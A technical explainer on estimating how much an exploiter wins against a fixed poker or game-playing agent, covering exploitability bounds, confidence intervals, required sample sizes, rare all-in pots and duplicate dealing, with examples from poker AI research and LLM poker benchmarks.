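# Variance reduction and confidence intervals for estimating an exploiter's winnings

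## What an exploiter's winnings say about its victim

An exploiter is an agent built or trained to win as much as possible against one particular opponent, the victim, whose strategy is fixed. Researchers use exploiters to look for weaknesses. An exploiter that wins steadily has found one, and its winnings set a minimum on how much the victim can lose to a well-prepared opponent. However, those winnings come from a finite number of games, and in a game such as poker, luck decides most of what happens in any single hand. The average can therefore be badly misleading on its own, so evaluators report a confidence interval with it and try to remove as much of the luck as they can.

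### Strategies, hidden information and best responses

The theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy for such a game gives a probability to each available action in every situation where the player might have to act. Chess has an optimal strategy that always picks a single move, but poker players need to randomize. If a player bet every strong hand and never a weak one, the opponent would soon learn that a bet meant a strong hand.

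Hidden information makes the difference. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes it through information sets, which are groups of situations that the acting player cannot tell apart, for instance because they differ only in the opponent's cards. A strategy has to use the same probabilities for its actions in every situation in a set.

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example, since each player moves without seeing the other's choice. Perfect play is to choose each gesture a third of the time. Suppose the victim instead plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, with one unit at stake per round. An exploiter that always plays paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average profit of 0.4 units per round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.4. Mixing the gestures averages these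 three numbers, so no strategy earns more than always playing paper. This makes it the best response, the strategy that wins the most on average against a given victim. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) proves that a best response without any randomness always exists, even when the victim randomises.

### Exploitability and the lower bound

Exploitability measures how much more a best response wins against the victim than it would against perfect play. "Perfect play" here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give a player the same average result, the value of the game. Write *u*(*e*, *x*) for the average winnings of exploiter *e* against victim *x*, and *v* for the value of the exploiter's seat. Then

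exploitability of *x* = (maximum of *u*(*e*, *x*) over all legal strategies *e*) − *v*

Rock-paper-scissors has value zero, so the exploitability of the victim that favors rock is 0.4 units per round. Exploitability is never negative, because an opponent can always play perfectly and win at least the game's value, *v*, on average.

The maximum is taken over every legal strategy, including that of any exploiter that follows the rules. The exploiter's true average winnings therefore cannot exceed the maximum, and subtracting *v* from them gives a lower bound on the exploitability. A partly trained exploiter that played paper and rock equally often would win 0.2 per round, which is a correct but loose lower bound on the exploitability of 0.4. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, base their whole evaluation method on this argument, which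 holds whether the exploiter is a neural network, a few hand-written rules or a person.

It matters that the exploiter plays legally. It may know the victim's full strategy, because a best response is by definition the answer to a known strategy, but it may not see the victim's cards. When the exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) looks ahead, it uses hands the victim could hold, in the proportions the victim's strategy implies, without seeing the victim's actual hand.

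In small games, researchers can compute the best response directly. *NashDreamer* (2026) computes each player's best response with a full pass through the game tree, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports an exploiter's winnings in toy poker games as a fraction of what a best response would win. Limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size, has about 10^14 decision points, and Bowling and colleagues could still compute exploitability there with an accelerated method. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, which makes a full pass infeasible, so the evaluator has to let an exploiter play and measure how many chips it wins.

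Ordinary matches between strong agents are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player only ties, on average, with an opponent that always plays rock. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves. Exploitability is also limited, because it measures only the worst case. Schmid points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

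### The value of a seat

The term *v* is easy to forget, but the bound can be wrong without it. Bowling and colleagues proved that limit hold'em favours the dealer when both sides play perfectly. Suppose the dealer's seat were worth 0.1 units per hand. An exploiter that always played as dealer could then win 0.1 units per hand from a flawless victim, and an evaluator who ignored *v* would report a weakness that does not exist.

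Alternating seats removes the problem. One seat is worth *v* and the other −*v*, so over equal numbers of hands the value averages out to zero, and the exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability as they stand. Heads-up (two-player) poker matches alternate as a matter of course. In games where the evaluator measures the seats separately, the standard quantity is NashConv, which adds up what a best response gains from each seat:

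NashConv = *b*₁ + *b*₂

Here *b*₁ is the average that a best response wins from the first seat, and *b*₂ is the average that another best response wins from the second. The two seat values cancel in the sum, so the evaluator doesn't need to know them. If the payoffs add up to a constant instead of zero, as in chess with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the evaluator subtracts that constant from the sum.

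Papers define exploitability differently, so their numbers aren't always directly comparable. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library, and *StratFormer* (2026) divide NashConv by the number of players. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses NashConv itself, without dividing. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses the larger of the two players' figures. From here on, "exploitability" means half of NashConv, which matches average winnings per hand with alternating seats.

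### Heads-up no-limit hold'em and its units

Most of the evidence comes from heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Before the deal, the two players put forced bets into the pot: the dealer a small blind, and the other player a big blind twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards (the flop) come next, then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), each followed by another round of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount from a set minimum up to the whole stack. Calling when there is no bet to match is known as checking. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. In the usual research format, the blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Resetting the stacks simplifies the statistics because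 it makes each hand an independent sample of the same game.

Researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). One big blind per hundred hands, the unit poker players use, is 10 mbb/h. Professionals consider 50 mbb/h a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, or 750 mbb/h on average. Timbers and colleagues list the same strategy at 1.50 big blinds because they add the losses from the two seats instead of averaging them. An agent whose exploitability exceeds 750 mbb/h would lose less against its worst opponent by folding every hand.

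Some strong programs have lost heavily by this measure. Slumbot and Act1, which took second and third place in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, were within 20 mbb/h of each other in direct play. Against local best response, a simple hand-built exploiter that looks one action ahead, both lost more than 3,000 mbb/h, and Slumbot lost several hundred more than Act1. A report should state whose winnings it gives, because the sign of a result can be ambiguous. For example, a newer agent trained by Kubíček and colleagues was level with a later version of Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h over 900,000 hands, and its "local best response value" was −1622.7 ± 158.9. The accompanying graph plots head-to-head performance against different methods, so the minus sign most likely means that the agent lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand to the exploiter. If the figure were the exploiter's own winnings,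 it would mean that the exploiter lost to the agent and found no weakness it could profit from.

### Means, standard errors and intervals

Rock-paper-scissors can also illustrate what the numbers after the ± signs mean. Suppose the paper-playing exploiter plays 100 rounds against the rock-loving victim and wins 52, draws 26 and loses 22. Its average result, the mean, is (52 − 22)/100 = 0.30 units per round. The true average is 0.4, but the evaluator does not know that.

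The standard deviation is the typical distance of one round's result from the average, and for these 100 rounds it is 0.81. The mean of many rounds varies much less than a single round does, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The mean's typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent rounds, which here is 0.81/√100 = 0.081. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, so here it is 0.30 ± 0.16, or from 0.14 to 0.46. The 95% is the method's success rate, meaning that if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

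The mean is an unbiased estimator of this exploiter's true average winnings, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals that value. But as an estimate of the victim's exploitability, it is too low on average whenever the exploiter does not play a best response.

When an evaluator measures the two seats in independent matches, their standard errors combine as √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). If the standard errors are 30 mbb/h in one seat and 40 in the other, the standard error of NashConv is 50. Exploitability is half of NashConv, so its standard error is 25. The formula does not hold if the two matches use the same cards.

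The lower end of the interval is the useful one for a claim about the victim. Lisý and Bowling's best result against Act1, the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested, was 3,302 ± 122 mbb/h. The lower end is 3,180, so they put every tested competition program's exploitability above 3,180 mbb/h with 97.5% confidence (a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side). That is more than four times what a player loses by always folding. The upper end, 3,424, limits only what this exploiter wins, and a better one might win far more.

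### Three gaps between the report and the truth

An imperfect exploiter lowers the reported number, sometimes by a lot. Against a victim that calls every bet, the best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of all hands, and it wins three quarters of those bets and loses one quarter, for a profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tried local best response on this victim. It won nothing when it could only fold or call. With large bets allowed in every round, it won 34 big blinds per hand because it bet too early, and with bets allowed only in the last two rounds, it won 49. All three results are valid lower bounds on the 50 big blinds per hand that the best response wins.

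A loss is even less informative. Against a program that used full card information but only a few bet sizes, the same exploiter lost 536 mbb/h when it kept to those sizes, although a full best response under the same restriction wins 90. The exploiter won 2,403 when it had 56 betting options in the last two rounds. Learned exploiters also fall short of the maximum. One that Timbers and colleagues trained in Leduc poker, a six-card toy game, won 4.07 of a possible 4.74 against a victim that acts at random. Playing more hands would measure these shortfalls more precisely but would not reduce them.

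Over a finite number of games, an exploiter's average winnings can land above or below its true average. The true average is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, but the observed average can exceed that exploitability. If the paper-playing exploiter had won 65 of its 100 rounds and lost 16, which takes only moderate luck, its mean would have been 0.49, above the victim's exploitability of 0.4. Luck can distort results even more in poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), language models played 5,000 hands each against a poker program that approximates perfect play. GPT-5.4 finished 290 mbb/h ahead in chips, but after a correction for luck, the estimate was a loss of 178 mbb/h. Judging by chips alone, a reader would have concluded that the model had found a large weakness in a program that was actually beating it.

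Picking the highest of several results biases the estimate upward. If ten identical copies of the paper-playing exploiter each play 100 separate rounds, the highest of their ten means will be about 0.52 on average, because it comes from the luckiest copy. Moravčík and colleagues report the largest of several local best response results for each program they tested. This hardly matters for Hyperborean, a 2014 competition program, because the four settings in their detailed results gave between 721 and 4,675 mbb/h, with intervals of about ±150 at most, so luck did not determine which was highest. Against DeepStack, the two highest results were −383 ± 219 and −428 ± 87, so luck could easily have determined which was higher.

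Only the last two errors, from finite games and from selection, are statistical. An evaluator can shrink the noise by playing more hands or by reducing the effect of luck on each hand's result, and can remove the selection bias by playing new games after choosing the exploiter. A confidence interval around the existing exploiter's winnings doesn't account for what a better exploiter would have won, which depends on search and training.

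## How many games an estimate needs

In heads-up no-limit hold'em, the result of a single hand typically differs from the long-run average by about 13 big blinds. A lead that professionals consider sizable, 50 mbb/h, is only 0.05 big blinds per hand. Luck averages out so slowly that an evaluator needs hundreds of thousands of hands to measure a lead this size.

### Hands for a given precision

The standard error, *s*/√*n* for *n* independent hands with standard deviation *s*, comes from adding up variances (the squares of the standard deviations). The total has variance *ns*² and standard deviation *s*√*n*, and dividing by *n* gives *s*/√*n* for the mean. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which the mean approximately follows when *n* is large. The half-width *e* of a 95% interval is therefore

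*e* = 1.96 *s*/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives the number of hands:

*n* = (1.96 *s*/*e*)²

The figure of 13 big blinds comes from *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), in which a poker program played itself for a million hands with a big blind of 2 chips. The standard deviation was 25.96 chips per hand, and 26.31 when the program played a much stronger one. With *s* = 13 and *e* = 0.05 big blinds, *n* = (1.96 × 13/0.05)², or about 260,000 hands.

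Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many hands, so ±25 mbb/h takes about a million hands and ±10 mbb/h takes 6.5 million. A match of 5,000 hands gives about ±360 mbb/h, so GPT-5.4's lead of 290 mbb/h in chips over a near-perfect poker program in a match of that length was within the margin of error.

Hands can also be expensive. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for a language model playing full no-limit hold'em, so 260,000 hands would cost about $18,000 to $78,000.

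### Hands to detect a win

An interval of ±50 mbb/h does not reliably detect a true win of 50. The evaluator can claim a weakness only if the lower end of the interval is above zero, which requires an observed mean above 50. If the true average is exactly 50, the evaluator misses the weakness in half of all matches because the observed mean falls short.

The probability of detecting a true win of a given size is the test's power. Evaluators often aim for 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the center. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so a true win *d* must equal (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors. Solving for *n* again gives

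*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) *s*/*d*)²

For a standard deviation of 13 big blinds and a true win of 50 mbb/h, this is about 530,000 hands. In Burch and colleagues' match against the stronger program, the weaker program had lost 50 ± 26 mbb/h after a million hands.

The evaluator has to guess *d* before the match, and the number of hands needed depends heavily on that guess. A true win rate of 1,000 mbb/h would take only about 1,300 hands to detect, but the normal approximation is unreliable in samples that small because a few very large pots can dominate them.

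### The exploiter's style sets the noise

The standard deviation depends on how both players bet, so 13 big blinds is only a starting point. One case in limit hold'em is simple enough to work out by hand. Billings and Kan (2006), in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, matched a player that always calls against one that always raises. They counted in small bets, the fixed bet size of the first two rounds. Each player puts 7 small bets into every pot, so each wins 7, loses 7 or, in 4.06% of hands, ties. The average result is zero and the variance is 0.9594 × 7² = 47.0, so the standard deviation is 6.86 small bets.

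A more realistic program, PsOpti4, had a standard deviation of only 4.69 when it played itself, because it folds bad hands before losing much. Against Vexbot, an exploiter that learns during the match, the standard deviation was 5.61, which raises the number of hands needed by 43%. Large pots matter because variance depends on squared results. Losing 10 bets once contributes as much as losing one bet 100 times.

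In no-limit hold'em the exploiter also chooses the bet sizes, and the noise varies far more. Lisý and Bowling ran local best response for 100,000 hands against each competition program, playing each of 50,000 deals from both seats. Their 95% intervals ranged from ±47 to ±163 mbb/h. Solving the interval formula for *s* gives *s* = *e*√*n*/1.96, the standard deviation that would produce the same interval if the hands were independent. The table shows the half-widths in mbb/h, followed by the implied standard deviations (in big blinds) in brackets.

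| Actions open to the exploiter | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | ±68 (11.0) | ±50 (8.1) | ±47 (7.6) |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | ±147 (23.7) | ±115 (18.6) | ±140 (22.6) |
| 56 betting options, all rounds | ±117 (18.9) | ±84 (13.6) | ±134 (21.6) |
| 56 betting options, last two rounds | ±152 (24.5) | ±104 (16.8) | ±122 (19.7) |

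The widest interval, ±163, implies a standard deviation of 26 big blinds. It came from matches in which the exploiter used the same bet sizes as Hyperborean's simplified model of the game. Lisý and Bowling estimate that variance reduction narrowed their intervals by roughly 20%. Without it, the standard deviations would range from about 9.5 to 33 big blinds.

A noisier exploiter can be the better choice if it wins enough more per hand. Against Act1, local best response won 407 mbb/h when it could only fold or call, and 3,302 mbb/h when it had 56 betting options in the last two rounds. The second version's results were 2.6 times as noisy, but it won eight times as much. By the power formula, detecting its win takes about 280 hands, compared with 2,700 for the first version.

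Measuring the size of the win to within ±50 mbb/h takes about 88,000 hands with the quieter version and 595,000 with the noisier one. The noisier version also takes longer to run. Lisý and Bowling needed up to half an hour for a batch of 1,000 hands with folds and calls only, and up to eight hours with 56 betting options. At those speeds, the quieter version would need at most 44 hours of computing and the noisier one up to about 4,800, although one machine could run 10 to 20 batches at once.

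### Claudico and Libratus

In 2015, four professionals each played 20,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They won 732,713 chips in total, or 91.6 mbb/h. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's builders, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

Those two facts put the standard error between 47 and 56 mbb/h, because the 90% level requires a mean of at least 1.645 standard errors and the 95% level requires 1.96. This implies a standard deviation of 13 to 16 big blinds per hand, even though the organizers had used duplicate dealing to reduce the effect of luck. If the professionals' true advantage was 91.6 mbb/h, a match with 80% power would have needed between 163,000 and 232,000 hands. With 80,000 hands, the chance of a significant result was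 at most 50%.

Human players often accept much less evidence. Ganzfried mentions a challenge match in which Dong Kim, one of the four professionals, beat Nick Frame by 139 mbb/h over 15,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, the interval would be ±208 mbb/h, so the result doesn't establish who was the better player.

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes the 2017 match in which Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals. Libratus won 147 mbb/h, significant at the 99.98% level according to Li and colleagues. That level corresponds to about 3.5 standard errors for a one-sided test or 3.7 for a two-sided test, and again implies a standard deviation near 14 big blinds. The match was 50% longer than Claudico's, as Schmid notes, but 50% more hands narrow an interval by only 18%. The larger margin mattered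 more, since a lead of 147 mbb/h would still have been about three standard errors above zero over 80,000 hands.

The 120,000 hands played against Libratus were not enough to rank the professionals. Kim lost the least, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that high variance makes a statistical comparison of the individual players impossible. If each played 30,000 hands, each average had a standard error of about 81 mbb/h. The difference between two players' averages then had a standard error of about √(81² + 81²) = 114 mbb/h, so it would have to exceed 224 mbb/h to be significant at the 5% level.

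The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator compares two exploiters in separate matches, except that each exploiter needs twice the usual number of hands. Detecting a difference of 50 mbb/h with 80% power takes about 1.06 million hands per exploiter.

Shorter matches need a way to reduce the effect of luck. Moravčík and colleagues asked each professional to play 3,000 hands against DeepStack. Chip counts alone would have given a margin of error of about ±465 mbb/h per player. AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about 4 big blinds in Burch and colleagues' tests, and with it DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against 10 of the 11 professionals who finished.

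### What a missing interval can hide

Readers can also use the formula to reconstruct an interval that a paper leaves out. For example, Timbers and colleagues report average winnings over 1,024 games of Leduc poker without intervals. One player was a nearly perfect strategy computed by an algorithm called CFR+, and the other was A2C, a much weaker learned agent.

Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.51 chips when both players played Leduc near-perfectly, with an ante of 1 chip and bets of 2 and 4. Timbers and colleagues don't state their stakes, but they cite the OpenSpiel library, whose version of Leduc uses the same ante and bets. If their stakes match, the half-width is 1.96 × 3.51/√1,024, or about 0.2 chips.

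When CFR+ played itself, the average from one seat was −0.094 chips. Both copies play almost perfectly, so this average estimates the seat's value. Its confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.12, so the result doesn't show which seat has the advantage. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 chips would take about 19,000 games.

Against A2C, CFR+ won 0.72 chips per game from each seat, which is clearly more than zero. Timbers and colleagues conclude that it won 30% of what a best response would have won. If the games in the two seats were independent, the interval for that share is 24% to 36%. It could well be wider, since results tend to vary more when play is weaker. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5.76 chips when one player called or raised at random, which would widen the interval to between 20% and 41%.

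### Hands that depend on each other, and players that change

All of these calculations assume independent hands between two fixed strategies. Resetting the stacks removes one source of dependence, but hands can still be correlated if an agent remembers earlier ones. A language model that sees earlier hands in its prompt might play cautiously for a while after a big loss. If the results of any two hands in a block of *m* have correlation *r*, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With blocks of 100 hands and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance nearly doubles, and so does the number of hands needed.

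The usual remedy is to treat each block as one observation. The evaluator averages the results within each block, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides it by the square root of the number of blocks. This works if the blocks are independent, for example because the agent's memory is empty at the start of each one. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses independent blocks of 100 hands as its observations when comparing how language models play poker.

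A change of strategy during the match is harder to correct for. Partway through the match, Claudico's builders removed its largest bets from the final betting round because they thought it was bluffing with the wrong hands. The professionals' win rate of 91.6 mbb/h is therefore an average over two versions of Claudico, and even without the noise it isn't a lower bound on the exploitability of either one.

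Exploiters that learn during the match cause a similar problem. Vexbot won an average of 0.012 small bets per hand over 300,000 hands against PsOpti4, with a standard error of 0.010, so this result didn't establish that it had an edge. A luck-corrected measure suggested that Vexbot took about 80,000 hands to find a winning strategy. When Billings and Kan dropped the first 130,000 hands, the average rose to 0.031, or 2.3 standard errors above zero. They admit that choosing the starting point after seeing the results is a "statistical crime". An evaluator can avoid this by freezing the exploiter first and counting only the hands played afterwards.

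Selecting a stretch of hands can make luck look like a decisive advantage. A player who always calls and one who always raises break even against each other in the long run, yet in one of Billings and Kan's matches, one player won about 0.25 small bets per hand over a stretch of 10,000 hands, which is 3.6 standard errors from zero. The ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of hands is fixed in advance, so an evaluator who wants to stop when the results look good needs a different kind of interval.

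### Rare all-in pots

In no-limit hold'em, a small share of hands produces most of the variance. Li and colleagues analyzed 71,439 hands played by language-model agents with stacks of 200 big blinds. In 237 of them, or one in 301, a player won or lost the whole stack. Those hands contribute 0.0033 × 200² ≈ 133 to the variance. If players had broken even on every other hand, the standard deviation would have been 11.5 big blinds.

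At that rate, 37% of 300-hand samples would contain none of these pots, and the standard deviation measured in those samples would be far too low. In a sample that contains one, that pot alone moves the average by 667 mbb/h.

The danger is greatest when large wins and large losses are not equally common. For example, an exploiter that wins half a big blind in 299 hands out of 300 and loses 200 big blinds in the remaining one loses 168 mbb/h on average. But in 37% of 300-hand matches, the large loss never occurs, and the evaluator sees 300 identical wins, a standard deviation of zero and an apparently certain profit of 500 mbb/h. Over 10,000 hands, about 33 such losses would occur, and the normal interval would be much more trustworthy.

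### Alternatives to the normal interval

The bootstrap is one way to handle moderate skew. The evaluator draws *n* hands at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. After several thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of these means. It suits skewed results because it can extend further on one side than the other. If hands within a block are related, the evaluator can resample whole blocks. However, resampling can't produce a loss that isn't in the observed hands, so for the 300 identical wins, the bootstrap interval also has zero width, at 500 mbb/h.

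Bounded-outcome intervals protect against unseen losses because they use the largest result the rules allow. If no hand can win or lose more than *B*, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

*B* √(2 ln(2/α)/*n*)

where α is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The formula is valid for any number of independent hands, whatever the distribution of results within the bounds. It is also very wide, because it allows for the possibility that every hand is an all-in pot. With stacks of 200 big blinds, ±50 mbb/h would take 118 million hands.

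Empirical Bernstein intervals use the measured standard deviation as well as the bound. A common version has half-width

*s* √(2 ln(4/α)/*n*) + 14*B* ln(4/α)/(3(*n* − 1))

The second term accounts for large results that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks quickly as *n* grows. With a measured standard deviation of 13 big blinds, an interval of ±50 mbb/h requires about 750,000 hands, nearly three times as many as the normal interval requires. The table compares half-widths in mbb/h for that standard deviation and stacks of 200 big blinds.

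| Hands | Normal | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 465 | 2,066 | 9,918 |
| 100,000 | 81 | 163 | 1,718 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 43 | 543 |

The normal interval is usually adequate for hundreds of thousands of hands with many all-in pots on both sides. The bootstrap is a useful check in smaller or visibly skewed samples. Empirical Bernstein is safer when an exploiter may have rare, large losses that the sample doesn't show, or when a claim has to hold without assumptions about the shape of the results.

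The bound has to come from the rules of the game, such as the stack size, because a later result could exceed the largest one in the sample. It applies to chips actually won, but a result corrected for luck can exceed it. Li and colleagues found this in Leduc, where no player can win or lose more than 13 chips but some corrected results were larger.

Some weaknesses are large enough to show even with the widest of these intervals. Lisý and Bowling's estimate of 3,302 mbb/h against Act1 came from 50,000 independent deals, each played from both seats. Hoeffding's inequality gives ±2,429 mbb/h for that many deals, so the lower end is 873 mbb/h, still more than the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by folding every hand.

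## Duplicate dealing: playing the same cards from both seats

Duplicate dealing removes some of the luck by having an exploiter and its victim play every deck twice, once from each seat. If the exploiter gets the stronger cards the first time, the victim gets them the second time. The idea comes from duplicate bridge. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues explain in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that many partnerships in duplicate bridge play the same deals, and each is scored only against others that held the same cards.

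For one hand of poker, the procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator fixes the order of the whole deck, including public cards that the players may never see.
2. The exploiter plays the hand from the first seat and the victim from the second.
3. The evaluator clears both agents' memory, so that neither can recognize the cards.
4. The agents swap seats and play the same deck again.
5. The average of the exploiter's two results counts as one observation.

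In an example from *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), Alice holds the ace and king of spades in seat 1, and Bob holds the 2 and 7 of hearts in seat 2. They then trade places, so Bob gets the ace and king. Suppose Alice wins 5 big blinds with the good cards and Bob wins 3 with them. Alice's two results are +5 and −3, an average of 1 big blind per hand. The paper's duplicate score is what Alice won minus what Bob won from the same position, or 2 big blinds. This is the total for both hands, so it must be halved before being compared with a figure in mbb/h.

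Each pair contains one hand from each seat, so the value of the seat cancels exactly. The effect of the cards cancels only if both hands are dealt the same cards. If the dealer and the agents share a random number generator, an agent that searches for longer uses more numbers and changes the later cards. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) gave the game and the agents separate seeds (the numbers that start a random generator) in *Seeding for Success*. They then fixed all the seeds and confirmed that repeated games played out identically.

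### The variance of a pair

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the exploiter's result in each seat, and *r* the correlation between its two results with the same deck. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, and averaging two results divides this by four:

variance of the pair's average = (*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²)/4 = *s*²(1 + *r*)/2

The average of two hands with independent decks would have variance *s*²/2. Duplication multiplies this variance, and the number of hands needed for a given precision, by 1 + *r*. It multiplies the standard error by √(1 + *r*). If *r* is −0.5, half as many hands give the same precision, or the same number of hands gives an interval 29% narrower. If *r* is zero, duplication doesn't change the precision, and if *r* is positive, it makes the estimate less precise.

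Duplicate dealing works best when an agent that never randomizes plays a copy of itself. The agent loses in the second hand whatever it wins in the first, so *r* is −1 and every pair averages zero.

### Why exploiters gain less

An exploiter and its victim play the same cards very differently, so the amounts at stake differ between the two plays of a deal. Suppose the victim bets modestly with a strong hand and wins 3 big blinds, while the exploiter bets its whole stack with that hand, gets called and wins 200. The exploiter's results are +200 and −3. It was lucky to hold the strong hand in the large pot, and the replay offsets very little of that luck.

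Some decks favor the exploiter from both seats, which raises *r*. For example, if the victim folds too often when the public cards include three hearts, an exploiter that bets heavily on such boards can win both hands of the pair.

Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, measured the effect in 21 heads-up no-limit matches from the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition, using 180,000 hands from each. Duplication reduced the standard error in every match, but usually not by much. The table gives three matches and the median, with the correlation each reduction implies.

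| Match | Winner's lead (mbb/h) | Reduction in standard error | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| hugh beat player kappa | 334 | 2% | −0.04 |
| Median of the 21 matches | | 9% | −0.18 |
| Hyperborean beat SartreNL | 112 | 21% | −0.37 |
| player kappa beat POMPEIA | 17,785 | 33% | −0.55 |

Player kappa lost to five of its six opponents, and in those five matches duplication cut the standard error by only 2 to 8%. But the most lopsided match, against POMPEIA, had the largest reduction. The raw interval for that match implies a standard deviation of about 104 big blinds per hand, so very large pots must have been common. When both players regularly put in most of their chips, the cards decide a pot of similar size in both hands, and much of the luck cancels. A big difference in strength therefore limits the benefit of duplication less than a big difference in how much the agents bet with the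 same cards.

The best evidence for an actual exploiter comes from Lisý and Bowling's local best response study. They narrowed their confidence intervals by 20% by combining duplicate hands with imaginary observations, which average a result over all the cards the victim could have held. That reduction means 36% fewer hands are needed for the same precision. If duplication alone had produced it, *r* would have been −0.36. Since imaginary observations also contributed, the true correlation was probably closer to zero.

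### Counting pairs instead of hands

The two hands of a pair depend on each other, so each pair counts as one observation. As Schmid notes, this halves the number of data points.

If 50,000 decks are played from both seats, with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand and *r* = −0.2, the pair averages have a standard deviation of 13 × √0.4 = 8.2 big blinds, which gives an interval of ±72 mbb/h. Treating the 100,000 hands as independent would give ±81. The mean is the same either way, but the second interval doesn't reflect the variance reduction from duplication. With a positive *r*, treating the hands as independent would be a more serious mistake, because the interval would be too narrow.

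If an agent learns from earlier hands, clearing its memory after every hand changes how it plays. The first computer poker competition avoided this problem by duplicating whole matches. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that the programs played limit hold'em in matches of 1,000 hands. The organizers reset both programs after each match and used each sequence of cards in two matches, with the seats reversed in the second. In the bankroll tournament, which ranked programs by total winnings, every two opponents played 40,000 hands against each other, which made 20 pairs of matches. The standard error was computed from the 20 results, one for each pair of matches.

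The winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up, BluffBot, by 0.051 small bets per hand, with a standard error of 0.017. A standard deviation computed from only 20 values is uncertain, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is a little too small. The *t* distribution accounts for this with a multiplier of 2.09, which gives an interval from 0.016 to 0.087.

The series tournament, which counted matchups won, had only six pairs of matches for every two opponents, so the multiplier rises to 2.57. Littman and Zinkevich had less confidence in these standard errors, with good reason. The standard error for Hyperborean against a program called GS2 was 0.0079 small bets per hand. Limit programs of that period had standard deviations near 4.7 small bets per hand, which would give a standard error of 0.043 for 12,000 independent hands. Duplication could account for the difference only if *r* were about −0.97,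 so it is more likely that the six results happened to fall close together.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform where language models play each other, uses the same design with shorter blocks. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals from both seats, in episodes of 100 hands. During an episode, the models see the full history, including both players' cards from every finished hand. The two runs of an episode therefore diverge as the models infer different things about each other's play, which weakens the correlation between the runs' results.

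The platform's intervals came from resampling episodes. A follow-up paper, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), kept the two runs of each poker episode together when resampling, and the intervals shrank to 0.90 of their former width. This corresponds to an *r* of about −0.19, although the intervals were for ratings based on who won each episode, not on chips. The paper's scheduler also plays the missing half of any unfinished pair, even when it has enough evidence about the two models to stop requesting new games.

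### Human opponents and larger tables

People remember hands they have already played, so duplicate matches against humans need two human players for each deck. In a challenge organized by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, two professionals each played 500 hands per session against separate copies of Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta. Each professional's cards went to the program in the other match, and the professionals' combined score decided the session.

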